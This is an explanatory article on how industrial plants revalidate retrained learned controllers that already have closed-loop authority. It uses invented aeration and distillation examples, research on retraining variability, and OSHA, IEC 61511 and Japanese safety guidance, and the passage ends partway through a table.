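# Revalidating retrained or updated learned controllers already in closed-loop control of industrial plants

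## What is a learned controller with closed-loop authority, and what counts as changing it?

A learned controller is plant-control software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data or in a simulator, not from rules an engineer wrote. It has closed-loop authority when it may change target values or valves without an operator approving each move. Sources differ on how common such controllers are. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) found few physical trials of reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The usual test bed was a set of connected tanks. *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop*, published by the vendor Imubit, gives the company's own count of over 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide.

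Eventually someone changes the model inside such a controller, or something around it, perhaps because the plant has gathered more data, power has become more expensive, or a sensor has worn out. The changed controller may behave differently from the one the operators came to trust. Revalidation means gathering new evidence about the changed controller before it takes over, and plant staff have to decide how much evidence they need.

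### How a plant is controlled

Wastewater treatment shows the parts well. In the common activated sludge process, microorganisms need oxygen to digest the organic matter in the water, so blowers force air into the tanks. This aeration often uses more than half of a plant's energy, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Optimize Dissolved Oxygen-Based Control Strategy for Aeration Process* (2021). Operators typically aim for 1.0 to 2.0 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre, because too little air deprives the microorganisms of oxygen, while too much wastes power, makes the sludge settle badly and can disrupt nitrogen removal.

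The plant uses a control loop to hold the oxygen level steady. A 2023 guide to securing plant-control systems from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the general form of such a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a correction from the reading and the target value, called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. Most such controllers use a formula with three tuning constants, known as PID, which is not learned.

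Loops can also be stacked, with one loop supplying the setpoint of the next. *Taking Ammonia-Based Aeration Control to the Next Level* (Anderson, 2019) describes such a stack at Denver's wastewater utility. An operator enters a target for ammonia, a pollutant that the microorganisms convert. An ammonia controller turns this target into an oxygen setpoint, an oxygen controller turns that into an airflow setpoint, and an airflow controller moves the valve. The utility had also tried letting the ammonia controller set the airflow directly. Over three months this used about 10% less air than plain oxygen control, but oxygen swung to undesirable levels, the valves moved too often, and the engineers could not easily define a safe condition for a failed controller or analyser. With the oxygen loop restored, that loop stays in control if something above it fails.

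Base-layer control means the conventional loops, alarms and interlocks that can run without the layers above them. An interlock blocks or forces an action when some condition holds, such as stopping a pump when its tank runs dry. Above the base layer there is often a supervisory controller, which collects data from the local controllers and sends them setpoints. A learned controller usually has this supervisory role. Imubit's, for example, runs on top of the existing control system and writes setpoints to it.

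The protective layer consists of limits, interlocks and shutdown systems that act regardless of the learned controller's output. In refineries and chemical plants it typically includes a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state once a reading crosses a threshold. NIST notes that engineers often keep this system independent of ordinary control so that a fault in one does not disable the other. The protective layer does not catch a poor setpoint that is within the limits. For example, an oxygen target of 1.0 held through a night of heavy load may be within every limit and still leave too much ammonia in the water by morning.

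### From simulator to closed loop

Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, set out the vocabulary of the training. At each time step the controller reads the state of the plant, chooses an action and receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

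R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count.

In many recent designs the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers adjusted during training. In service, the network calculates a setpoint from plant readings. Model predictive control, the main conventional alternative, uses an explicit plant model to plan moves several steps ahead and solves a new optimisation problem each time. The learned policy was optimised beforehand, during training, and Lawrence and colleagues point out that calling it optimal assumes the training environment is identical to the real plant.

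That assumption is one reason a first rollout usually goes in stages. Engineers fit a simulator to the plant's recorded history and train the controller in it. In shadow mode, the controller then computes actions from live data, but nobody carries them out. In advisory mode, it recommends actions and an operator decides whether to enter them. Closed-loop control comes last. Vendors divide the stages between simulation and closed loop differently. The *Deployment Checklist* from Acaysia, a small supplier, separates shadow and advisory mode and sets exit criteria for shadow mode, including a completed safety review. Imubit has a single advisory period and acknowledges that there is no universal benchmark for ending it. Before closed loop, it also calls for trained operators, interlocks in place and a finished management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before altering equipment,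 procedures or control software. This process can take months. At the Japanese chemical maker ENEOS Materials, operators entered the controller's recommendations by hand for six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored.

### An invented example: the aeration controller

This example plant and its numbers are invented. The plant has one aeration basin and a learned controller that sets the dissolved-oxygen target. Every 15 minutes, the controller reads the inflow, the inlet and outlet ammonia, the oxygen level, the water temperature and the time of day. It then writes a target between 0.8 and 2.5 milligrams per litre, and conventional oxygen and airflow loops adjust the air supply to reach it. Software outside the model rejects any target beyond those limits. If the controller stops sending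 targets, the oxygen loop returns to a target of 2.0 milligrams per litre.

Engineers trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator that they had fitted to two years of plant records. The reward at each step is

r = −(w_E × E + w_N × V)

where E is the blower energy used since the last step, in kilowatt-hours, and V is 1 if the outlet ammonia is over the plant's limit and 0 if it is not. The weights w_E and w_N fix the price of each. (These are two numbers in a formula, and have nothing to do with the thousands of weights in the network.) The controller has held closed-loop authority for a year.

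All of this is plausible. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, describes an aeration controller of nearly the same design, which minimizes blower energy plus a penalty for breaking discharge limits. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, describe another harm from too little air, spikes of the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, trained a supervisory policy for anaerobic digestion, another part of the treatment works, on 2.7 years of simulated operation.

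Similar software has been used on real aeration basins. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) describes a model in Tucson, Arizona, that advised operators on aeration from April 2022 to July 2024; the operators used 65% of its recommendations. At the California utility EMWD, the software acted directly. The vendor, Rockwell Automation, compares a month of ordinary PID control with the following month, when a machine-learned model adjusted the loop and the plant used as much as 31% less air. The comparison is weak because load and weather change between months, but the case shows that a utility has let such software act on its own.

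The invented plant now undergoes four changes. The engineers retrain the controller with another year of data. Management, after seeing the power bill, asks for a heavier penalty on energy use. A technician replaces the outlet ammonia sensor with one of another type, and the plant installs a new blower. Somebody in the control room will probably call each of these changes an update.

### What differs after an update

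A version is one fixed set of model weights together with the settings, data mappings and software needed to run it. An update replaces one version with another, whichever of these parts changed. Many changes besides retraining therefore count as updates, and each kind affects the running controller differently.

When engineers retrain the controller with an extra year of data, they keep the same training code, settings and reward. This controller trained in a simulator, so the new data reaches it indirectly. The engineers refit the simulator, which might now reproduce last year's cold spring, and then train the controller in it again. The retrained controller has new weights, possibly with every number changed, but the same inputs, limits and software. For the same six readings, the old version might have written 1.6 and the new one 1.4.

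Replacing the training dataset also changes only the weights, but it differs from adding a newer year of data, which normally keeps the old records, because it can remove conditions those records covered. If the engineers drop every storm day because the sensors misread in heavy rain, for example, the new weights are trained without any storm data. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a data-driven model may not hold far outside the conditions of its training.

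Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training and that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network and the learning rate, which scales each correction during training. Changing the learning rate affects the finished controller only by giving it different weights. Changing the discount factor γ, another hyperparameter, also changes the objective the weights are trained to meet. With 15-minute steps and γ = 0.9, an ammonia breach four hours (16 steps) ahead counts for 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of a breach now. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 85%. Delays of that length are common in aeration. Anderson's charts show one zone in Denver still under heavy aeration 3.75 hours after the outlet ammonia had dropped below its target.

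The heavier energy penalty changes the reward and is intended to change the controller's behaviour. Suppose that lowering the oxygen target from 1.5 to 1.2 on a quiet night saves 20 kilowatt-hours and adds, on average, 0.01 of a 15-minute step spent over the ammonia limit. Ignoring discounting, with w_N at 1,000, the extra risk subtracts 10 points. If w_E is 0.4, the energy saving adds 8 points and the best policy stays at 1.5. If w_E is raised to 0.6, the saving adds 12 points and the best policy drops to 1.2 on every such night. Designers choose such weights carefully. In the learned pumping controller of *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019), tank level counts for more than power because an overflow is worse than a high bill, and the penalty for leaving the band between 3 and 7.2 metres is much larger than the reward for staying inside it.

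Constraints are awkward because engineers can set them either in training or outside the model. If a limit is a penalty in training, changing it means changing the weights. If it sits outside the model, like the 0.8 and 2.5 at the invented plant, engineers can change it in a minute without changing the weights, and the controller may then start writing targets it could never apply before.

Adding or removing an input changes the shape of the model. A network built for six readings cannot take a seventh without new weights, and the older records may not contain the seventh. Replacing the ammonia sensor seems a much smaller change, since the signal keeps its name and its place. Anderson found that ion-selective probes can be unstable at low ammonia concentrations, while colorimetric analysers, which measure a colour reaction, may not sample often enough. If the invented plant swaps a probe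 for an analyser, the same weights receive a steadier number that may be out of date. If the engineers also rescale the signal, they have changed a data mapping and so made a new version. If they only connect the analyser, the version stays the same even though the meaning of one of its inputs has changed.

New runtime software can also change a controller's behavior without changing its weights. Rounding may differ in the last decimals, which hardly matters to an oxygen target, but changes in how the software fills in missing readings, converts units or times its cycle can matter a lot. Comparing the two weight files would not reveal these changes.

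The remaining case is the new blower. The controller's files are identical to the last bit, but the plant now responds differently to the same target. The new blower may deliver air faster or use less power at low speed, in which case the trade-off settled in training was for the old one. This is not strictly an update, since no version has replaced another, but it belongs here because the evidence for the controller came from a plant that has since changed. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, treats changes to the process as a cause of model drift, a loss of accuracy that is more often gradual.

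A single release can combine several of these changes. For example, engineers might retrain the controller after the blower is installed and also raise the energy penalty. A controller that keeps learning in service produces new versions without a release.

### Three answers

A plant could make a changed controller repeat the original stages before it gets its predecessor's authority. The new version would run in shadow mode, then in advisory mode, and return to closed loop only after operators had watched it on live data. Alternatively, the plant could treat the change as routine maintenance, installing the new version under its ordinary procedures and monitoring it. A third option is to use regression tests, which are repeatable tests of whether a new version does worse than the old one on something that used to work, and let a version that passes go straight into control. Under the first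 policy, the retrained aeration controller might spend the next six months making recommendations. Under the second, it could be setting oxygen targets the same afternoon, and under the third, the date would depend on the tests.

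## Why can retraining change how a controller behaves?

The more a retrained controller's behaviour can differ from its predecessor's, the more fresh evidence it needs. Experiments on learned models give several reasons to doubt that the difference will be small, even when engineers keep the training code, settings and reward and only add a year of data. Most of these experiments used simulators, video games or image collections, one used a physical robot arm, and none took place in an operating plant. They are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of its size at a treatment works.

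### Training the same controller twice

Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, the order in which it receives the data and, in reinforcement learning, some of the actions it tries. A program generates all of these numbers from one starting number, the seed. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a test on a simulated hovering task in which the learning curves coincided for five training runs with the same seed but spread substantially for five runs with different seeds. Reusing the original seed will not keep a retrained controller close to the old one, because the same random numbers now act on different data.

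In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two average curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. A follow-up, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), noted that every paper Henderson's group had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues later found that five-run comparisons on a set of Atari games produced a false difference more than half the time.

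In their 2017 experiments, Henderson and colleagues also changed settings and the reward. With one algorithm, replacing two layers of 64 units with layers of 400 and 300 lowered the average score on the running task from 2,201 to −1,180. With another, multiplying every reward by the same constant could change the result a great deal, even though it does not change which policy is best. Training failed when the constant was very small. At the invented aeration plant, an engineer who divided both w_E and w_N by 1,000 to tidy up the reward would be asking for exactly the same behaviour but might get a different controller.

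Recent papers differ on how much performance varies between training runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review of learned control for physical systems such as fluid flows, warns that performance can vary significantly between runs and gives 5 to 20 random seeds as normal practice. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found little variance between seeds on simulated goal-reaching tasks, with average variances of about 0.003 to 0.004. If success runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.004 is a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. That may be small when comparing learning methods, but it might matter to a utility that has to meet an ammonia limit.

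Averages can also hide how much controllers retrained with different seeds differ. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) tested retrained policies in a simulation of a bow on a string. When five policies each played from the same ten starting conditions, their averages over the ten starts spread by only 1.3 points, compared with 19.4 points between starts. But for individual playing conditions, averaged over three starts, the median standard deviation across twenty seeds was 10.3 points.

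Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a physical robot arm to put a ball in a basket by imitating a human operator. One type of policy, trained four times on the same 50 demonstrations with different random seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. Two other types showed no clear seed effect. Testing the same trained policy twice changed its score by 2 out of 10 on average, so some of the spread is measurement noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 9.

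Process-control studies are less helpful. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), for example, trained many controllers for a simulated chemical process and reported learning curves for the best ones. No published figure appears to exist for how much retrained controllers vary at an operating plant, so a plant manager who wants to know how much of a change is due to chance has to measure it.

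### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers could accept this spread if their tests identified the good runs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why ordinary tests often don't. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but set aside for testing. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and something other than the equations determines which one is found.

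Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease also varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

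Models do worse on unusual inputs. More importantly for updates, identical training runs can produce models that fail differently on those inputs. Suppose a wastewater plant serves a ski resort, so that in its records a heavy ammonia load always came with cold water. A network can learn to raise the oxygen target in response to the load, the temperature or a mixture of both, and all of these score the same on the records. If last year's version responded mostly to load and the retrained one responds mostly to temperature, nobody notices the change until a factory discharges ammonia into the sewer in July, when the water is warm and the retrained controller raises the oxygen target too little.

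Cowling's robot arm had this kind of problem. The operator began the demonstrations with a pause, typically of about three seconds. Some trained copies of the policy that had scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 reproduced the pause so thoroughly that the arm never moved in many attempts. With 200 demonstrations, the four copies failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts, but succeeded at similar rates when they did start. Cowling suspects that randomness in training mainly affected how strongly each copy learned to pause.

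### New errors behind a better average

Even a version that really is better on average can fail where the old one succeeded. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such a case a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different initial weights were both 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Assuming an even split, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and fix errors on as many. Moving from a much older design to the newer one cut the error rate sharply, but about 3% of the images were still negative flips, which the old classifier got right and the new one got wrong.

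No correct oxygen target exists to compare a controller's choice with, so a plant would have to define a flip by its outcome. Suppose the old aeration controller would have broken the ammonia limit on 20 days of a test year, and the retrained one breaks it on 14. If the retrained controller prevents 15 of the old breaches but causes 9 new ones, the total falls by 30%, but operators still face nine breaches on days the old controller would have handled. Finding the flip rate, here 9/365 or about 2.5%, requires comparing the two controllers day by day.

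Engineers can train a new model to avoid negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. For two networks of the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new model's error rate only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. To use the method on a controller, engineers would first have to decide which of the old version's actions were good.

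A retrained controller's behavior can also depend on exactly when training stops. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied game-playing programs that estimate a value for each available action and take the one with the highest value. A single training update changed the chosen action in about 10% of game situations. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5%. When the team asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

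This churn may affect plant controllers less than game-playing programs. A game offers a few distinct moves, so a slight change in the estimated values can switch the program from one move to another. A controller that outputs a continuous oxygen target would more likely move from 1.50 to 1.49. A controller that decides whether to start a second blower is more like the game-playing programs, because it also chooses between distinct actions.

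### Records made under the old controller

The new data used to retrain a plant's learned controller come from a process that the old version was already running, which can limit the benefit of retraining. If that version never let oxygen fall below 1.3 under a heavy load, the year's records don't show what would have happened at 1.0. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) calls this the "identifiability trap", in which a controller that holds the process steady removes the variation from which a model could learn how the process works.

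In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) copied a trained game-playing program, froze the original, and continued training the copy only on games that the original played. The copy's performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. The data contained few examples of moves that the original avoided, so the copy could come to overestimate some of those moves without being corrected. In a related experiment, they mixed in games that the learner had played itself. A share of 10% to 20% helped substantially, and an even mix removed the problem.

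A plant that continues training its controller only on its own operating records faces a similar problem. The problem is smaller for a controller trained in a simulator, because it can try its own actions there. But engineers also rely on the records to fit the simulator, and the records can mislead them.

A stripped-down version of the aeration plant, with no delays, shows how. Let a be the ammonia level and o the oxygen level, both in milligrams per litre above or below their usual values. More oxygen lowers ammonia:

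a = −3o + d

where d stands for everything else that affects ammonia, such as a change in load. The controller raises oxygen when ammonia rises:

o = 0.2a

Every point in the records then lies on the line a = 5o. An engineer who fits a straight line to the records without accounting for the controller will conclude that an extra milligram of oxygen adds five milligrams of ammonia, when it actually removes three. A new controller trained in a simulator built from that fit would learn to cut the air when ammonia rises.

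This example is the extreme case of a general result, because only the controller moves the oxygen. *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that, as noise comes to dominate closed-loop records, a fitted plant model approaches the negative inverse of the controller, where the minus sign comes from the usual way of writing feedback. If operators also change the target for reasons unrelated to ammonia, the estimate moves closer to the true −3 as those changes account for more of the variation.

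Engineers who know about the problem have other remedies. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) contrasts methods that account for the controller with direct identification, which treats the records as if no controller had been acting. Direct methods can need a correct model of the noise to avoid the bias, according to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026). But *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) notes that the bias is sometimes too small to justify a more complicated method. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) adds that models intended for control are sometimes better when built from closed-loop data than from open-loop data. Engineers therefore need not discard a plant's records, but they should know how much of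 the movement in them came from the controller.

The data change again once the new version takes over, because its actions differ from its predecessor's and can bring the process into states that the training records did not cover. Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the action error and demonstrates it on a simulated oscillator with one moving part. In a much larger simulation, the effect was severe, but retraining reversed most of it.

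### A simulated flow controller, retrained twice

Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, simulated turbulent flow over a wall, where friction wastes energy. An established method, opposition control, measures the fluid's velocity towards or away from the wall at a short distance above it, then blows or sucks fluid through the wall at the opposite velocity. This weakens the eddies that cause the friction. In the simulation, it cut drag by 22.7%. Practical sensors sit at the wall and cannot measure the velocity above it, so the team trained a network to estimate that velocity from the friction at the wall and left the control law unchanged.

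The team trained the network on about 5,000 control cycles from a run under the standard method. On held-out data from that method, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true velocity. When the team used the estimates to drive the wall, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five cycles and to zero within twenty, and the simulation broke down soon afterwards.

Small errors had moved the flow away from the conditions in the training data. The network had also been adding false fine-scale motion, too weak to affect the offline score. When the wall imposed this motion on the flow, the sensors picked it up, and the unfamiliar input made the next estimate worse. Within ten cycles the fine-scale energy had grown about a hundredfold. Smoothing, a common remedy, helped little. In a test with simpler estimators, averaging over time roughly doubled the time to breakdown but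 made the estimates less accurate throughout.

Cavallazzi and colleagues stabilized the loop by filtering out the finest scales, about which the wall sensors carry little information, and rescaling the rest to match the energy pattern of the training data. But this controller cut drag by only 14.6% over a test of about 1,000 cycles. The team then retrained the network on about 1,000 cycles of its own closed-loop run, and again on the run that followed.

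| Controller | Latest training data | Average drag reduction | Trend during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method with the true velocity | none | 22.7% | reference value |
| Original network, stabilised | run of the standard method | 14.6% | falling |
| After the first retraining | run of the original network | 21.0% | falling, less steeply |
| After the second retraining | run of the once-retrained network | 19.7% | steady |

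Two rounds of retraining stopped this controller's decline and recovered about five of the eight percentage points that separated the stabilised network from the standard method. Operators who regard every retraining as a threat to a working controller should take this into account, since sometimes the old version has drifted out of the conditions it was trained for.

The study also shows that an offline score is a poor basis for approving a new version, since a correlation of 0.99 was followed by a collapse within twenty cycles. Shadow mode can miss this kind of failure too, because the network's output never reaches the process. Even the closed-loop averages could mislead. An engineer choosing by average would have installed the first retrained version, which averaged 21.0% against the second's 19.7% but was getting worse.

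How far this result applies to plants is uncertain. The team published one result for each stage and did not report variation across random seeds, so part of the gap between 21.0% and 19.7% may be due to chance. The learned part was an estimator feeding a fixed control law, whereas the aeration controller's network chooses the setpoint itself. The simulation also supplied the true velocity at every cycle as the retraining target, which a physical channel with sensors only at the wall could not do.

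### When rare conditions drop out of the data

Training reduces a network's average error, or raises its average reward, over the training data. A condition that makes up little of the data has little influence on the weights, and a network no longer trained on that condition can lose what it had learned about it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Each retraining in the flow study used only the latest run, so the data from the standard method dropped out. The retrained controller may have become less able to cope with a large disturbance, but the team did not test this.

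Suppose the invented plant's original two years of records include ten storm days, or 1.4% of the total. If the third year is mild and has no storms, training on all three years lowers the share to 0.9%. If the engineers instead start from the old weights and train only on the new year, the share is zero. This second procedure is more likely to erase what the old version had learned about storms, although it is quicker and looks like the smaller change because the controller starts from weights that already work.

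Direct evidence of forgetting in plant controllers is limited. Lippi states that a network that keeps adapting to its latest sample will follow current conditions closely but forget the wider range of states, citing earlier work rather than measuring the effect. Lippi considers this loss harmless in a simple repetitive task, but suggests storing older samples and mixing them into the training where conditions switch abruptly.

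Good control makes the shortage worse, because the better the old version was at preventing ammonia breaches, the fewer recoveries its records contain. After several successful years, the newest data may include hardly any. A simulator helps because engineers can include as many storms in training as they like, but they still have to check that refitting it to a mild year has not made its simulated storms less accurate. This risk is greater when the simulator is fitted purely to data, because a model built on physical principles may remain accurate beyond the conditions in its records, as Lawrence and colleagues note.

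## What do safety rules and official guidance require when a controller's model changes?

Where process-safety rules apply, engineers generally have to review a retrained controller before they install it, but none of the main American, European and Japanese texts appears to call for returning it to shadow or advisory mode. The binding rules mostly predate learned controllers and cover all kinds of plant changes, while the texts that discuss retraining in any detail are mostly voluntary.

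### Management of change

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has regulated changes at hazardous plants since 1992. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), the rule as it stood in that year's federal code, covers any process that involves a threshold quantity of a listed chemical and, with some exceptions, any process with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place. It would not cover the invented aeration basin, because sewage contains only milligrams of ammonia per litre and the rule lists only ammonia solutions stronger than 44%. It would cover a distillation column holding 20,000 pounds of hexane, so a second invented example is a learned controller that sets the temperature target of such a column.

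The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before each change, someone must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs and who must authorise it. The employer must inform and train affected workers before start-up. For the retrained column controller, the technical basis could be a year of heavier feed, and the main safety issue could be whether the new version runs the column closer to its pressure limit.

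The rule does not specify how much evidence the review needs. In a letter about control software, OSHA (1992) called the standard "performance-oriented" and stressed the flexibility it gives employers. One company might approve the new version after a week of simulation, while another might require a month in shadow mode.

The paragraph on managing changes does not mention software, but other official texts do. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management*, a nonbinding appendix to the rule, lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, along with changes in alarms and interlocks. The US Department of Energy's handbook chapter *Management of Change* (2004) counts as a change any alteration that could affect the control or integrity of a covered system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives European inspectors of major-hazard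 sites similar criteria in its own *Management of Change* (2017), which lists changes in supporting IT programmes and control-room configurations. A plant that retrained the column controller without any review would probably struggle to defend this to an inspector.

According to OSHA's appendix, a checklist and an authorised person's approval may be enough to review a change whose impact is minor and well understood, while a complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approvals from operations, maintenance and safety staff. Retraining takes little effort, but nobody knows its impact before testing the new weights, so it is hard to classify as minor and well understood, at least until a plant has done it several times.

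OSHA also requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, the plant's written file on its chemicals, technology and equipment. A modification too small to change the file needs no such review but still goes through management of change, unless it is a "replacement in kind" (OSHA, 1996). OSHA expects the file to include loop diagrams, flow charts and descriptions of control and interlock systems. If engineers give the column controller another input or wider limits, they probably have to correct the file and therefore carry out the review. If they only retrain the controller, the file may still be accurate even if every weight has changed, in which case no pre-startup review is required.

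Temporary changes need a review too. OSHA's appendix attributes a number of catastrophes to temporary changes and recommends setting a time limit on them. The Joint Research Centre lists plant trials meant to improve performance as changes. A closed-loop trial of the retrained controller would therefore come after the review. Shadow mode is easier to justify before the review because the controller's outputs never reach the column.

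The plant also has to update and revalidate its whole hazard analysis, but only every five years. If engineers retrain the column controller every quarter, it will go through 20 versions in that time, and most will be replaced before the next analysis. A plant that wants every version reviewed therefore has to rely on management of change.

### Could a retrained model be a replacement in kind?

The exemption for replacements in kind could remove even that review. OSHA defines the term as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new pump with the same rated flow, pressure and materials as the old one would qualify. OSHA (2006) confirmed that such a replacement needs no management-of-change procedure. It also confirmed that the paragraph on managing changes does not require employers to document that the replacement was in kind, though they must still keep information about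 the equipment itself. If retraining qualified, a plant could change its controller's behaviour and have no record that anyone had considered the consequences.

Whether a retrained network qualifies for exemption from review depends on the specification. Suppose the column's specification lists twelve inputs, a temperature target between 68 and 75 °C and a new target every five minutes. Every retrained network would meet it, and so would a network with random weights if other software enforced the range, so meeting this specification is no reason to exempt a new version from review.

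The specification could instead identify the exact weights. Reinstalling an identical copy after a disk failure would then be a replacement in kind, but installing a retrained model never would be.

A design specification could instead define how the controller must behave. The plant might require every version to keep the column below its pressure limit in 500 simulated disturbances, and to do no worse than its predecessor in any of them. An engineer could argue that a retrained version that passes satisfies the design specification, just as a pump from another manufacturer can. OSHA's definition of "replacement in kind" does not require the replacement to be identical, so the argument has some force.

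The comparison with the pump is weak, though. The physics of a pump is well known, so engineers can measure it at a few flows and infer how it will behave in between. They cannot do this with a network, because networks with equal test scores can behave differently on unusual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Passing tests on 500 disturbances therefore does not show how the controller will respond to a different one. OSHA does not appear to have published an interpretation on retrained models. Until it does, the safer reading is that retraining is a change and still needs a review, though a short one is justified if the controller passes a good set of tests.

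The Joint Research Centre also exempts "instrument or control system changes within pre-defined parameters", and gives the example of a temperature that may fluctuate within a range. The example suggests that operators and controllers may move a target within its range without a review each time, which is necessary for a plant to run at all. The exemption does not seem to cover retraining, even if the new version's targets stay within the same range as the old one's, because retraining replaces the software that chooses the target. The same document lists IT programmes among the things whose changes need review.

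### Changes to safety instrumented systems

The shutdown systems called safety instrumented systems have their own standard, IEC 61511. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the clause in the American edition that requires management of change for any alteration to such a system other than a like-for-like replacement. The international standard's chapter on modifications requires engineers to analyse how the proposed change would affect safety, obtain authorisation, return to the earliest design stage the change affects and repeat the work from there, including the tests. For example, engineers who want to raise the pressure at which the column shuts down must return to the safety requirements.

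The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (the lowest) to 4. For a function that the plant rarely needs, SIL 1 means that it fails on average 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and SIL 2 means 0.1% to 1%.

An optimising controller usually falls outside IEC 61511 because it has no safety function. It sets targets for the ordinary control system, and engineers design the shutdown system to work whatever those targets are. The controller would fall under the standard if its learned software could change the shutdown threshold.

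Retraining an optimising controller can still affect the risk that the shutdown system is supposed to control. Let D be the number of times a year that the column reaches its shutdown pressure, and p the probability that the shutdown system then fails. The expected number of accidents per year is

f = D × p

If D is 0.1 and p is 0.01, f is 0.001, or one accident in 1,000 years. If the retrained controller saves steam by running closer to the pressure limit, and this raises D to 0.5, f rises to 0.005, or one accident in 200 years, even though the shutdown system has not changed.

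IEC 61511 requires plants to compare how often they actually need a safety function with what they assumed in the design. But at the new rate, the column would reach its shutdown pressure only once every two years on average. If engineers retrain the controller every quarter, they will have replaced the version several times before the comparison can detect a change. They therefore have to estimate the effect on D before installing the new version, and the management-of-change review is the natural place to do it.

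### Japan's guidelines for learned components

Japan has unusually detailed official guidance, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The guidelines apply to refineries and chemical plants and cover five uses of machine learning, including the optimisation of plant operation. They are not binding, and Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) sent them to local fire authorities as advice in its notice of the second edition, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について*.

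The guidelines prohibit assigning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher to a learned component. The Liaison Council based this limit on international discussions as of March 2021 and intended to revise it as those discussions progressed. If an assessment assigns the component SIL 2 or higher, the engineers have to redesign the system, for example by relying more on conventional interlocks.

Below that limit, the component gets a risk-avoidance grade of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Grade 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower grades do not correspond to any SIL. For equipment that does not need a full SIL assessment from the start, the grade comes from a table, based on the harm a wrong output could do and the part people play in acting on it.

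| Harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms the output first | Output is only extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Other injury needing medical care, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
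| Scratches, or direct damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
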